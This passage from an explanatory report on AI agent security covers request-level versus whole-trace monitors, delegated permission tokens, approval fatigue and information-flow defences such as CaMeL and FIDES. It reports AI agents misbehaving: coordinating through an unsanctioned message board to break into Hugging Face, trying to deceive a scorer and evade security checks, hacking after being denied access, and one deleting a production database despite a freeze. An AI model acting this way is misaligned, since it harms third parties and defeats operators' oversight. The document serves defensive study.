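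This weakens the figure of 700 attackers and the table of motives more than the number of messages, because those two findings depend much more on the AI analysts' judgement. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board, and the investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had sent them.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases others, and it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis, valued at about $400,000. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators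 influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

Hugging Face provides a partial check on both reports. It reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events before it knew OpenAI was involved. Its records confirm that a large group of automated agents broke in, but they can't show what the agents were trying to achieve.

### Whether the agents colluded

Two of the four tests for collusion are easy to apply here. The agents communicated constantly, and they harmed third parties, including Hugging Face and the Modal customer.

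Showing that the agents' actions depended on one another takes more care, because many of the agents were copies of one model and might have behaved alike without any contact. Two agents, for example, separately came up with the idea of personal mailboxes a few hours apart. But similarity can't explain why an agent dropped its plan to email a researcher after a veto, or how hundreds of agents came to use credentials that one of them had found. Nobody tested the effect of the messages by removing some and watching what the agents reading the board did instead, but the investigators could trace many messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that acted on them.

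It is doubtful whether the board meets the test of concealment. One agent called it a "covert mailbox", and many looked for ways to deceive the scorer or get past automated security checks, but they rarely wrote about hiding from people. The messages were on OpenAI's server, where its staff could read them, although they were full of abbreviations and hard to follow without context. The board therefore counts as open but unsanctioned coordination, like the GitHub messages in AISI's tests.

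The case still meets the broader definition of covert collusion, which requires only that operators cannot easily see the coordination. OpenAI's staff had seen the first board in June but had missed how much the agents could do with it. The second board had tens of thousands of cryptic messages, which would have been hard to follow without other software.

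## Why checking one request at a time misses these harms

The agents built their first message board from ordinary requests to a package service, using a credential that OpenAI had given them. A check on any one request would have found a valid credential and a file to save. It could not have shown how many agents were using the service this way, or what they would do with what they learned. Many of the harms described so far also came from a series of requests that each looked acceptable.

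### The payroll file

Suppose a company has an office agent that can read the payroll file and send email. The company wants it to add up the month's salaries for the finance director in one task and email a partner firm to arrange a meeting in another, but doesn't want salary data to leave the company. It therefore makes a rule that once the agent has read the payroll file, the agent may not email outsiders for the rest of that task.

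| What the agent does in one task | Under the rule |
|---|---|
| Reads the payroll file | Permitted |
| Emails the partner | Permitted |
| Emails the partner, then reads the payroll file | Permitted |
| Reads the payroll file, then emails the partner | Forbidden |

A request-level control checks each request *r* alone, like a function *f*(*r*) that returns "allow" or "block". It lets a trace *r*₁, *r*₂, ..., *r*ₙ through if it allows every request in the trace. The company needs *f* to allow the payroll read and the email to the partner for its normal work. But then *f* also allows the forbidden sequence, which consists of only those two requests. The control can stop that sequence only by blocking all payroll reads or all emails to the partner, and either choice prevents legitimate work.

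A control that checks each request separately lets through any sequence of allowed requests, whatever their order or number. It therefore can't exactly enforce a rule about the order, number or combination of requests. Better judgement about individual requests doesn't help, because this limit applies even to a filter that makes no mistakes.

A filter that reads the email might still notice a pasted salary table. But if the agent writes "we could not go above 52,000 for this role", the sentence looks like ordinary negotiation to anyone who doesn't know where the figure came from. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a content filter can find a social security number in an email but can't tell that the agent read confidential deal data before writing it. An employee who has to approve the email can't tell either, unless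 the approval screen also shows what the agent has read.

### What a monitor of the whole trace can enforce

Enforcing the payroll rule takes very little memory. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) uses almost the same rule, "No Send after FileRead", to show how a monitor can work. The monitor starts in a state that means the program has not read a file. When the program reads one, the monitor switches to a second state that permits everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it.

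Schneider wanted to know which rules such a monitor could enforce if it had only the steps so far and the power to stop the program. He proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A safety property meets three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make it acceptable.
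- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

The payroll rule meets all three. Ordinary access control does too, since the bad thing is a single forbidden operation.

"Every customer eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't replied yet may still do so. A monitor could enforce a 20-step limit on replying, but only by stopping the agent before it exceeded the limit, so the customer still wouldn't get a reply. Schneider also shows that a monitor can't enforce a limit measured in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

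The payroll rule also falls short of the company's goal, which is for outsiders to learn nothing about salaries from the agent's emails. Whether an email reveals a salary depends on whether the agent would have written something different if the salary had been different. A monitor can't check this because it has no access to the run with the different salary. The company therefore has to use a stricter rule that it can enforce, which also blocks harmless emails about lunch. Methods that label data and track where they go are meant to reduce the number of harmless emails blocked.

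Even an enforceable rule depends on how well the company builds the monitor. Every step must pass through the monitor, and the agent must not be able to alter it. The definition of "send" must also cover every way of sending data, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in a system. For an agent, loading an image from a website may be one of them.

### Monitors that can make mistakes

Some rules for agents are harder to check than the one in Schneider's simple example. A program can check whether an agent has opened a particular file, but enforcing a rule against emailing personal data requires judging whether an email contains any. A language model or other classifier has to do this, and it will sometimes be wrong.

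Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes the resulting trade-off. Making a filter stricter catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions. For any fixed body of information, there is a best achievable trade-off that no filter or combination of filters can improve on. Adding the agent's history can't make this best trade-off worse and may make it better. A company that has reached the limit of what single requests reveal can therefore improve only by giving its filters more information.

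This result covers a single decision, but an agent can change its approach after being blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that agents sometimes found other unsafe routes after a control blocked a direct violation. The survey concludes that no current system reliably closes the gap between making each action safe and making the whole task safe. A filter's accuracy on a fixed list of actions may therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent will behave once the filter starts blocking it.

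### Actions that depend on earlier steps

A $40 refund is correct if the customer returned the goods and wrong if the company has already paid it, but the billing agent's request may be identical in both cases. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which proposes a system for checking such actions, lists factors that may determine whether an agent can go ahead, including the current state of the company's records, what the agent has shown the user, whether someone has already given authorisation, and whether the agent has tried the same operation before.

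Sometimes the only missing information is a running total. If the company limits each payment to $1,000, an agent can make ten payments of $900 to the same person without breaking the limit. A daily cap per recipient would stop the second payment, but enforcing it requires tracking how much each recipient has already received that day. Ray shows that a monitor can do this with one counter for each recipient and day.

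Prompt injection can also depend on a sequence of steps. In another of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, a customer service agent opens a support ticket containing planted instructions and then discloses account data. Opening tickets and answering questions about accounts are both part of its job. A record of both steps would show that the disclosure followed text from an outsider, but most of the agent's legitimate answers also follow such text. The monitor would still need a way to check whether the outsider was entitled to that account's data.

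### Valid credentials used for the wrong purpose

Suppose the support assistant finds an administrator's key in a shared folder and uses it to search the customer database. The database receives a genuine key with sufficient permissions, but the agent's trace shows that it took the key from a file a few steps earlier and that nobody issued the key for this task. A monitor with that trace could enforce a rule against using credentials the agent found while working.

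The agent's trace would not have shown the Salesloft Drift theft, because the thieves used the stolen tokens without going through the agent. But Salesforce's records of the requests could show one integration suddenly exporting far more than usual. "The whole trace" can therefore mean different records, kept by different companies, and a monitor may have access to only one of them.

A longer record also doesn't always show what the user authorised. When Replit's agent emptied a production database, the order to freeze all changes was in the conversation, so a monitor that compared the command with the conversation could have found the conflict. If the instruction had been vaguer, that comparison would not have shown clearly whether the command was authorised. Dehghantanha lists over-broad tokens as a typical precondition for attacks through APIs and cloud services. Narrower tokens limit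 the damage even when the user's intent is unclear.

### Harm split across sessions and accounts

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as many honest applicants do. The company providing the model had to compare requests from many sequences of use to recognise the fraud.

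A filter that considers only the current request must treat identical requests the same way. If it blocks nine out of ten cover-letter requests from fraudsters, it also blocks nine out of ten identical requests from honest applicants. Request history can separate the two groups, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it does so reliably only if the service can link the requests to the same actor. Stronger identity checks make linking easier, but they reduce users' privacy and may exclude some people.

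An espionage campaign shows how divided work can escape notice. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected intruders using its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers' software divided the work into technical tasks for separate agents, and each task appeared legitimate on its own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

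Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. This sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims.

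This supports the argument for looking at patterns over time, but a pattern takes time to emerge, and some of the intrusions had succeeded before Anthropic recognised this one. The account also comes only from Anthropic, which could observe the use of Claude but not the rest of the operation. Anthropic gives no figures for how many individual requests its filters blocked. It responded in part by improving its classifiers for cyberattacks, so it evidently still expected filtering to help.

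Anthropic later reported a much larger case in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accuses three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of around 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. One example prompt simply asks for expert data analysis. The pattern became clear when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

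An agent with memory can also carry harm from one session into another without anyone using several accounts. In a survey of research up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tests threats building up across sessions, so developers had no standard way to test defences against them.

### Harm spread across agents

Rate limits take some account of earlier requests, but usually only those made with the same credential. Suppose a service allows each agent 60 requests a minute, and 700 agents, roughly the number that attacked Hugging Face, each make 50. Every agent stays within its limit, but together they make:

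700 × 50 = 35,000 requests a minute

Lowering the individual limit creates the same dilemma as the payroll rule. To keep 700 agents to a combined 3,500 requests a minute, the service would have to limit each one to five. An agent working alone on a legitimate task would then be limited to a twelfth of its previous maximum speed.

A limit on the combined total avoids this, but the total could be the same whether 700 agents were attacking one target or doing 700 separate jobs. The service would also need to know which agents belong together. If the agents shared one credential, the service could easily count their requests, but its log might not show which agent made each one.

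Agents can cause harm together without sending many requests. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that separates its advisory staff, who know about pending deals, from its traders. An advisory agent reads confidential deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent. If the trading agent's answer contains related information, the advisory agent ends up with information from both sides of the barrier. Neither agent needs to break a rule that applies to it alone. To prevent this, the bank has to keep a shared record of what each agent has accessed and update it as they work.

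Such a record is useful only if someone acts on it. In June 2026, OpenAI staff linked an alert to agents' use of a message board, but the evaluation continued.

### What request-level controls can guarantee

Request-level controls are still useful. If a control blocks every command that deletes the customer database, no trace that passes through it contains such a command, however long the agent runs, whatever it has read and however many agents work together. Kaptein and colleagues, who argue for rules on whole traces, accept that access control is "genuine enforcement" because it removes entire categories of action. A written instruction to the agent only makes those actions less likely.

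The guarantee covers any rule that an operator can state as a condition on each individual request. An operator can ban known dangerous commands, allow connections only to approved destinations, and refuse tokens with broader scopes than an agent needs. The operator can also enforce the payroll rule with certainty by giving the agent no way to contact outsiders. That would work well for an agent that only prepares salary reports, but poorly for the office agent, which arranges meetings with partners.

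These controls are also fast. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that checking a rule and blocking an action adds milliseconds of delay. The controls don't always make agents less useful, either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that, in one benchmark, fixed checks immediately before an action improved both safety and the share of tasks completed. Without them, an agent could make a forbidden change that silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to complete correctly.

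Filters that rely on a classifier offer weaker protection, because the classifier can misjudge a request, but they may still stop serious harm. According to Anthropic, such filters would have blocked the break-ins it disclosed in July, even though each involved many steps. An attack usually depends on several steps succeeding, so blocking one essential step can be enough to stop it. This helps defenders when at least one step is recognisably dangerous, but not when every step looks like normal work.

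Many products sold as guardrails use more than the current request. *guardscope* (2026) describes some that screen only inputs and outputs and others that check sequences of actions. *PolicyGuide* (2026) notes that even guards that read the whole conversation may step in only when the agent proposes a risky action, and may not track which required steps the agent has skipped. Buyers therefore need to ask what information a guardrail uses. Newer systems such as *VIGIL* (2026) and *Tether* (2026) apply formal rules to an agent's whole trace.

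Banning certain requests also doesn't limit what an agent can do with the requests that remain. In early July, OpenAI restricted the kinds of request that agents could send to its package service, but within days the agents were using the service to leave each other messages again.

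## Giving agents narrow, traceable and revocable permissions

Restricting an agent's requests is easier if the agent has little access. Many agents have broad access because the quickest way to connect one is to give it a token for a user's whole mailbox or a developer's whole account. Researchers and payment companies have proposed instead giving each agent a single-task permission that others can trace and the user can withdraw.

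### Permission that follows the task

To let an agent book a holiday within a budget, South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would store the user's card with the booking service and have the service enforce the spending limit. The service would then refuse any purchase over the limit, even if the agent attempted one. They object to giving the agent the card number and telling it to stay within the budget, because the limit would then depend on the model behaving reliably and resisting planted instructions.

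Least privilege for a task has to be narrower than an OAuth scope, such as permission to send email. Permission to book a holiday should cover one trip and a fixed amount of money, and end when the agent finishes or runs out of time.

### One delegation, step by step

Suppose Ana authorises a travel agent, which is an AI agent, to spend up to $600 on one trip to Lisbon before Friday. The travel agent leaves the flight to a specialised booking agent. Each of these hand-overs creates a token:

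| | Ana's token | Travel agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Given to | Travel agent | Booking agent |
| Purpose | One trip to Lisbon | The flight for that trip |
| Spending limit | $600 | $350 |
| Expires | End of Thursday | End of Wednesday |
| Further delegation | One more step | None |

*SentinelAgent* (2026) describes tokens with much the same contents, in a chain that must start with a human user. A purchase could then work like this:

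1. Ana logs in, reviews the limits and signs the first token.
2. The travel agent signs the second token, which includes a digital fingerprint of the first so that nobody can attach it to a different chain.
3. The booking agent finds a $320 flight and sends the airline its request with both tokens.
4. The airline's software checks the newer token and then Ana's. It verifies each signature, confirms that the newer token's limits fit within Ana's, and makes sure that nobody has revoked either token.
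5. The software compares the purchase with the limits and sells the ticket.

If Ana decides on Tuesday not to travel, she revokes her token. The booking agent's token then stops working too, because the airline checks the whole chain. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a proposed system of this kind, the service repeats the full check each time instead of relying on an earlier result. Revocation only prevents new purchases, so if the agent bought the ticket on Monday, Ana still has to ask the airline for a refund.

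The booking agent can't give itself a $700 limit, because delegated authority may shrink but not grow. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) expresses this rule with sets. If *A*₁ is the set of actions that Ana permits and *A*₂ is the set that the travel agent passes on, then for a chain of *n* tokens:

*A*ₙ ⊆ ... ⊆ *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁

Each set of permissions lies within the one before it, so the last agent can never do anything Ana did not permit, however long the chain is.

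The rule compares each token only with its parent, so the tokens an agent issues can together exceed that agent's own limit. The travel agent could give the booking agent $350 for a flight and a hotel agent $350 for a room. Each limit is below $600, but they add up to $700. Enforcing Ana's total requires a running count of what all the agents have spent. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one system that tracks budgets and session history for this purpose.

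Revocation is also more complicated when people share agents. If Ana and a colleague have both authorised the same booking agent, it should still be able to handle the colleague's trip after Ana revokes her authorisation. The survey describes a design called VERA that removes one link in the chain of authorisations and keeps the shared agent available as long as another valid authorisation leads to it.

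### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

The airline can check this chain only if each agent has its own identity. South and colleagues propose three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and gives details such as its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which connects the other two and sets out what the agent may do.

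Separate identities also help after something goes wrong. If each agent has its own credential, the operator can see which agent made a request and stop only that one. Cancelling a shared credential stops every agent that uses it. However, a valid identity doesn't show that an agent is behaving well, because a hijacked agent keeps its identity.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage when nobody notices a theft. The thieves who took Drift's tokens used them for at least ten days. Tokens that expired after an hour would have been much less useful, unless the thieves had also taken the refresh tokens that renew them. But an agent working overnight may lose access halfway through, which tempts developers to choose long lifetimes or automatic renewal.

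### Access lists and capabilities

An access list names the people and programs that may use a resource. If a customer database has a support assistant on its list and returns any record the assistant requests, someone without access can trick the assistant into retrieving records for them. Security researchers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

Capabilities would limit which records the assistant can request. Ordinary code could identify the sender from a verified email address, then give the assistant a capability for that customer's record only. A stranger might still get the model to try to look up another customer's address, but the model would have no capability for that customer's record.

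An OAuth token is like a capability because whoever holds it can use it. But a token for the whole database doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, since the assistant can use it to access the record of any customer named in an email. The protection comes from tying the permission to a particular record.

Access lists make revocation easier than capabilities do, because the owner can delete a name from the list. A capability may have passed through several programs, so the owner needs an expiry date or a way to cancel it. Capabilities also offer less protection when an agent needs many of them at once. An assistant that answers two customers in one session could hold valid capabilities for both customers' records and still send one customer's details to the other.

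### What current standards provide

OAuth's token exchange extension can record that Ana authorised one agent, which then passed the work to another. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that recording this chain does not narrow the agents' permissions. The extension does not calculate a smaller permission at each step or restrict which permitted actions an agent may combine.

The July 2026 version of MCP tightened authorisation in six ways. For example, a client now has to check which authorisation server sent a response if the response names one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes these changes as clarifications of established practice that introduce no fundamentally new concepts.

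Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) forbids servers from passing on tokens meant for other services, which prevents a mail server from reusing the agent's token elsewhere. It also tells clients to request only the scopes they need. But a client that needs another scope should request it together with all those it requested before. An agent that begins by reading files and later needs to write one ends up with a token for both, so its access tends to grow during a long session. The scopes in the specification's examples name kinds of action, such as reading files, and none is equivalent to Ana's trip or her $600.

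Several research proposals would narrow an agent's authority at each step of delegation. The Agent Identity Protocol combines an agent's identity, its reduced authority and the delegation history in one chain of tokens, which agents could use with MCP. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares this protocol with other designs, including a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, for tracing an agent's authority back to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that such proposals largely agree on preserving the chain and reducing authority at each step, but describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus.

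### Rules for individual tool calls

An operator can also limit an agent without changing the services it uses. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a program between the agent and its tools. The program checks each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule can cover the details of a call as well as the tool, so an agent might be allowed to message only Alice.

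A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. At first, the rules only let the agent find that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to a chat service, so the model proposes access to the tools needed to do this.

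A separate logic solver then checks whether each change widens the agent's permissions. Changes that only narrow them take effect automatically, but any that widen them need the user's approval. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the rule-writing model follows it and proposes access to the email-sending tool, the solver detects that this would widen the agent's permissions, and the user can refuse.

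Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated attacks, mainly with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share of successful attacks dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful in both. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Progent's rules also helped Claude Sonnet 4, which was already more resistant. Its share fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

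These results do not test the approval step, because the researchers automatically accepted every request to widen the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The attacks mostly failed because the rule-writing model did not grant the permissions they needed. When a person reviewed the first rules and every later request to widen them, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a user would see far fewer prompts than if every tool call required one.

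Many of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues believe even people would struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Progent also doesn't cover false or harmful text that an agent writes to its user without making a dangerous tool call. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand.

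### Signed payment mandates

Payments suit task-based permission because software can easily check amounts, sellers and dates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

If Ana is present, she sees the final purchase and signs both mandates. If she is away, she signs open mandates that set her limits in advance. The agent later signs closed mandates for one purchase, and the seller and the payment companies check them against those limits. An open mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copied the mandate could not use it without that key. The agent shows each company only the limits it needs to check, so the airline doesn't have to learn how much more Ana was willing to pay.

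AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to carry out the checks, and the screen where Ana gives her consent must not rely on a language model. Otherwise, the agent could show her one purchase and have her sign for another. The current version does not cover delegation between agents, so it does not specify how the travel agent would pass its mandate to the booking agent.

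Google developed AP2 and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which gives banks and sellers evidence of what a user approved. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported both contributions in April 2026. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two as complementary, with AP2 defining how a user expresses consent and Verifiable Intent defining how others verify it.

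The FIDO Alliance has also set up a group on agent authentication, which it says is chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. But these standards were still unfinished in September, when the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), described secure user authorisation and revocable limits as work still to be done.

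Card companies are working on the same problem through EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards and has released a draft framework for comment. The framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### Human approval

A person who approves an action lets the agent take it once. Clicking "always allow" gives the agent standing permission, often for future actions the person hasn't seen.

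South and colleagues suggest using policies to settle common cases in advance and leaving rare or sensitive ones to a person. Ana's agent could search for flights freely and buy one within her limits, but it would need her approval to spend $650. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) allows a rule that several people, such as two managers out of three, must approve an especially risky delegation. Irreversible actions are also good candidates for approval, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that approval prompts show whether the user could recover from an action.

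*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line. Ana would need to see the price, the seller, the dates and the refund terms. A programmer needs to know which files a command would change, but the command may run a script whose contents the prompt does not show.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

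Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on approval fatigue. The company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue can explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but not why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command early on. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also used the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with review by another model.

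Its data from real use also support this. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most prompts probably concern safe actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. By contrast, users reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Reviewers of agents' code also become more lenient with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code changes from agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to 42.4% in the tenth where they had the most. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers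 had not become more lenient about everything.

Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because it had improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality, but they consider habit a better explanation because reviewers also commented less. A company that relies on human approval could test whether its reviewers approve changes out of habit by occasionally inserting one they should reject.

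### Tasks that are hard to specify

Ana can state a spending limit exactly, but "a quiet hotel near the conference" is much harder to turn into a rule. South and colleagues consider formal rules well suited to limiting resources, such as making a folder read-only, and less suited to open-ended tasks. Plain language is more flexible, but the meaning of terms such as "sensitive data" can vary with context.

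In one proposed compromise, the user describes the limits in plain language, a model translates them into formal rules, and the user checks the result. Software can then enforce the rules reliably, even if the agent later follows a planted instruction. But the user has to notice any mistake in the translation, and someone who clicks through permission prompts may approve the rules just as quickly.

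Some tasks also change along the way. In Progent's example, the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read Alice's email, so it can't finish the task if the operator fixes its permissions at the start. But if an email can widen those permissions, an attacker can widen them too by sending one.

Narrow access also takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a simpler defence that removed whole tools let through more attacks than Progent did and left the agent less useful.

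An agent that is denied access may try to get around the restriction. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a user denies permission, and Irregular's agents turned to hacking after "access denied" errors. Operators therefore need to remove stray passwords and other routes around the limits, and give the agent a way to report that it can't finish the task.

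### Valid tokens and invalid purposes

Suppose a fraudulent website persuades Ana's travel agent to spend $590 on a hotel that does not exist. The signatures are genuine, the trip is to Lisbon and the price is within her limit. A list of approved sellers would stop this purchase, but it would also exclude any honest hotel that Ana had not thought of.

An action's purpose is harder to check when the task has passed through a long chain of agents. Each agent may summarise the task for the next, until the final action is what *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls "authenticated but semantically detached from the original authorization". A token can carry Ana's original wording along the chain, but somebody still has to judge whether a particular hotel fits it.

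An agent can go wrong in this way without an attacker. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they had been asked to do. Tokens also limit only actions that require them. The agent in AISI's tests opened its own GitHub accounts, which anyone can do, so a narrower token from AISI would not have prevented that.

Narrow tokens don't solve the payroll problem either. The office agent needs one token to read the payroll file and another to email the partner firm, and neither would show that a figure in an email came from the file.

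## Tracking where data came from and where they may go

Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, keeps the labels attached while an agent works, and restricts where labelled data may go. The labels give the company a record of where a salary figure came from, which the office agent's tokens can't provide.

The idea of labelling data with where they came from and where they may go dates from the 1970s. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey that covers its use with agents, concludes that unsafe behaviour can arise from what influenced an action as well as from the action's content. Labels record that influence, which a filter can't detect from a finished email alone.

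### Two labels and two checks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each piece of data has two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. The other lists the people who may read it.

When an agent combines *x* and *y* to produce *z*, the labels combine too:

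- *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted.
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), so only people who may read both sources may read the result.

If Ben and Carla may read one report, and Carla and Dan may read another, only Carla may read a summary of both.

Nobody can reliably trace which parts of the input a language model used to write a particular sentence. In the simplest systems, everything the model writes therefore gets the combined label of everything it has read so far.

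Before the agent sends anything, ordinary code can make two checks. The trust check passes if only trusted data influenced the decision to send. The reader check passes if every recipient is allowed to read the data. A strict policy requires both checks to pass. A looser one requires only one, so a user can deliberately send a secret to someone new as long as no outsider influenced the decision.

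### An email that asks for a contract

Suppose Ben tells his agent to deal with his unread email. One message comes from a stranger who claims to be a business partner's lawyer and asks for a confidential contract to be sent to a new address. Only Ben and Carla, the finance director, may read the contract. The labels develop like this:

| Step | Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
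| 1 | Ben's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| 2 | The stranger's email | Untrusted | Ben, the stranger |
| 3 | Everything the model has read after opening the email | Untrusted | Ben, the stranger |
| 4 | The contract | Trusted | Ben, Carla |
| 5 | Everything the model has read after opening the contract | Untrusted | Ben |
| 6 | The proposed email with the contract | Untrusted | Ben |

The trust check fails because the stranger's email influenced the decision to send. The reader check fails because Ben is the only permitted reader. So even the looser policy blocks the outgoing email.

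The code compares only the labels and the recipient, so its decision is the same even if the model concludes that the lawyer is genuine and that Ben has already agreed. The mail tool labelled the message untrusted before it reached the model, and the model can't change the label. If the request turns out to be genuine, Ben can approve that one email.

The labels also block a harmless message. Carla may read the contract, but after step 5 the agent can't send her a note about it, because she was not a permitted reader of the stranger's email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, called label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

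One remedy is for the agent's software to store data, such as the email, in a variable (a named container) and show the model only the variable's name. The model can still call a tool to forward or file the contents, but they don't affect the labels on the rest of its work because it hasn't read them. An office agent that handled the payroll file this way could still email a partner about lunch.

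### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2025, builds a whole agent around this remedy. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the system improves on his 2023 Dual LLM design. In that design, one model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, and a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

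Suppose Ben asks his agent to send the contract to the address in his last email. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. The planning model turns Ben's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model finds the address in the email and returns it in a fixed format.
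4. The interpreter stores the address in a variable and records that it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the policy for the email tool, which might require a trusted recipient. If the address isn't trusted, the interpreter asks Ben.

A planted instruction in the email can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the email. The instruction might still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. Willison's original design had no defence against that, but CaMeL catches the wrong address at step 5.

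In CaMeL, the interpreter's records are called capabilities. They are tags that show where a value came from and who may read it, whereas Hardy's capabilities carry permission to use a file.

### How FIDES differs

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, plans one action at a time. It hides a tool's result only if showing that result would make the labels on the model's context more restrictive. The model can therefore read trusted results and adjust its plan. It can also open a hidden variable, but this tightens the limits on what it can do afterwards. A CaMeL program can contain branches for different results, but the planning model has to write them in advance.

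FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answers. Suppose Ben wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested in his last three emails. The planner's next step depends on whether there is such a request, so it queries the quarantined model, which can only return yes or no. An attacker could make that answer false, but it is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the date and names in a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading the contents.

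### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals (Costa and colleagues count 36). The attacker's instructions are planted in data that the agent reads. Researchers measure how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

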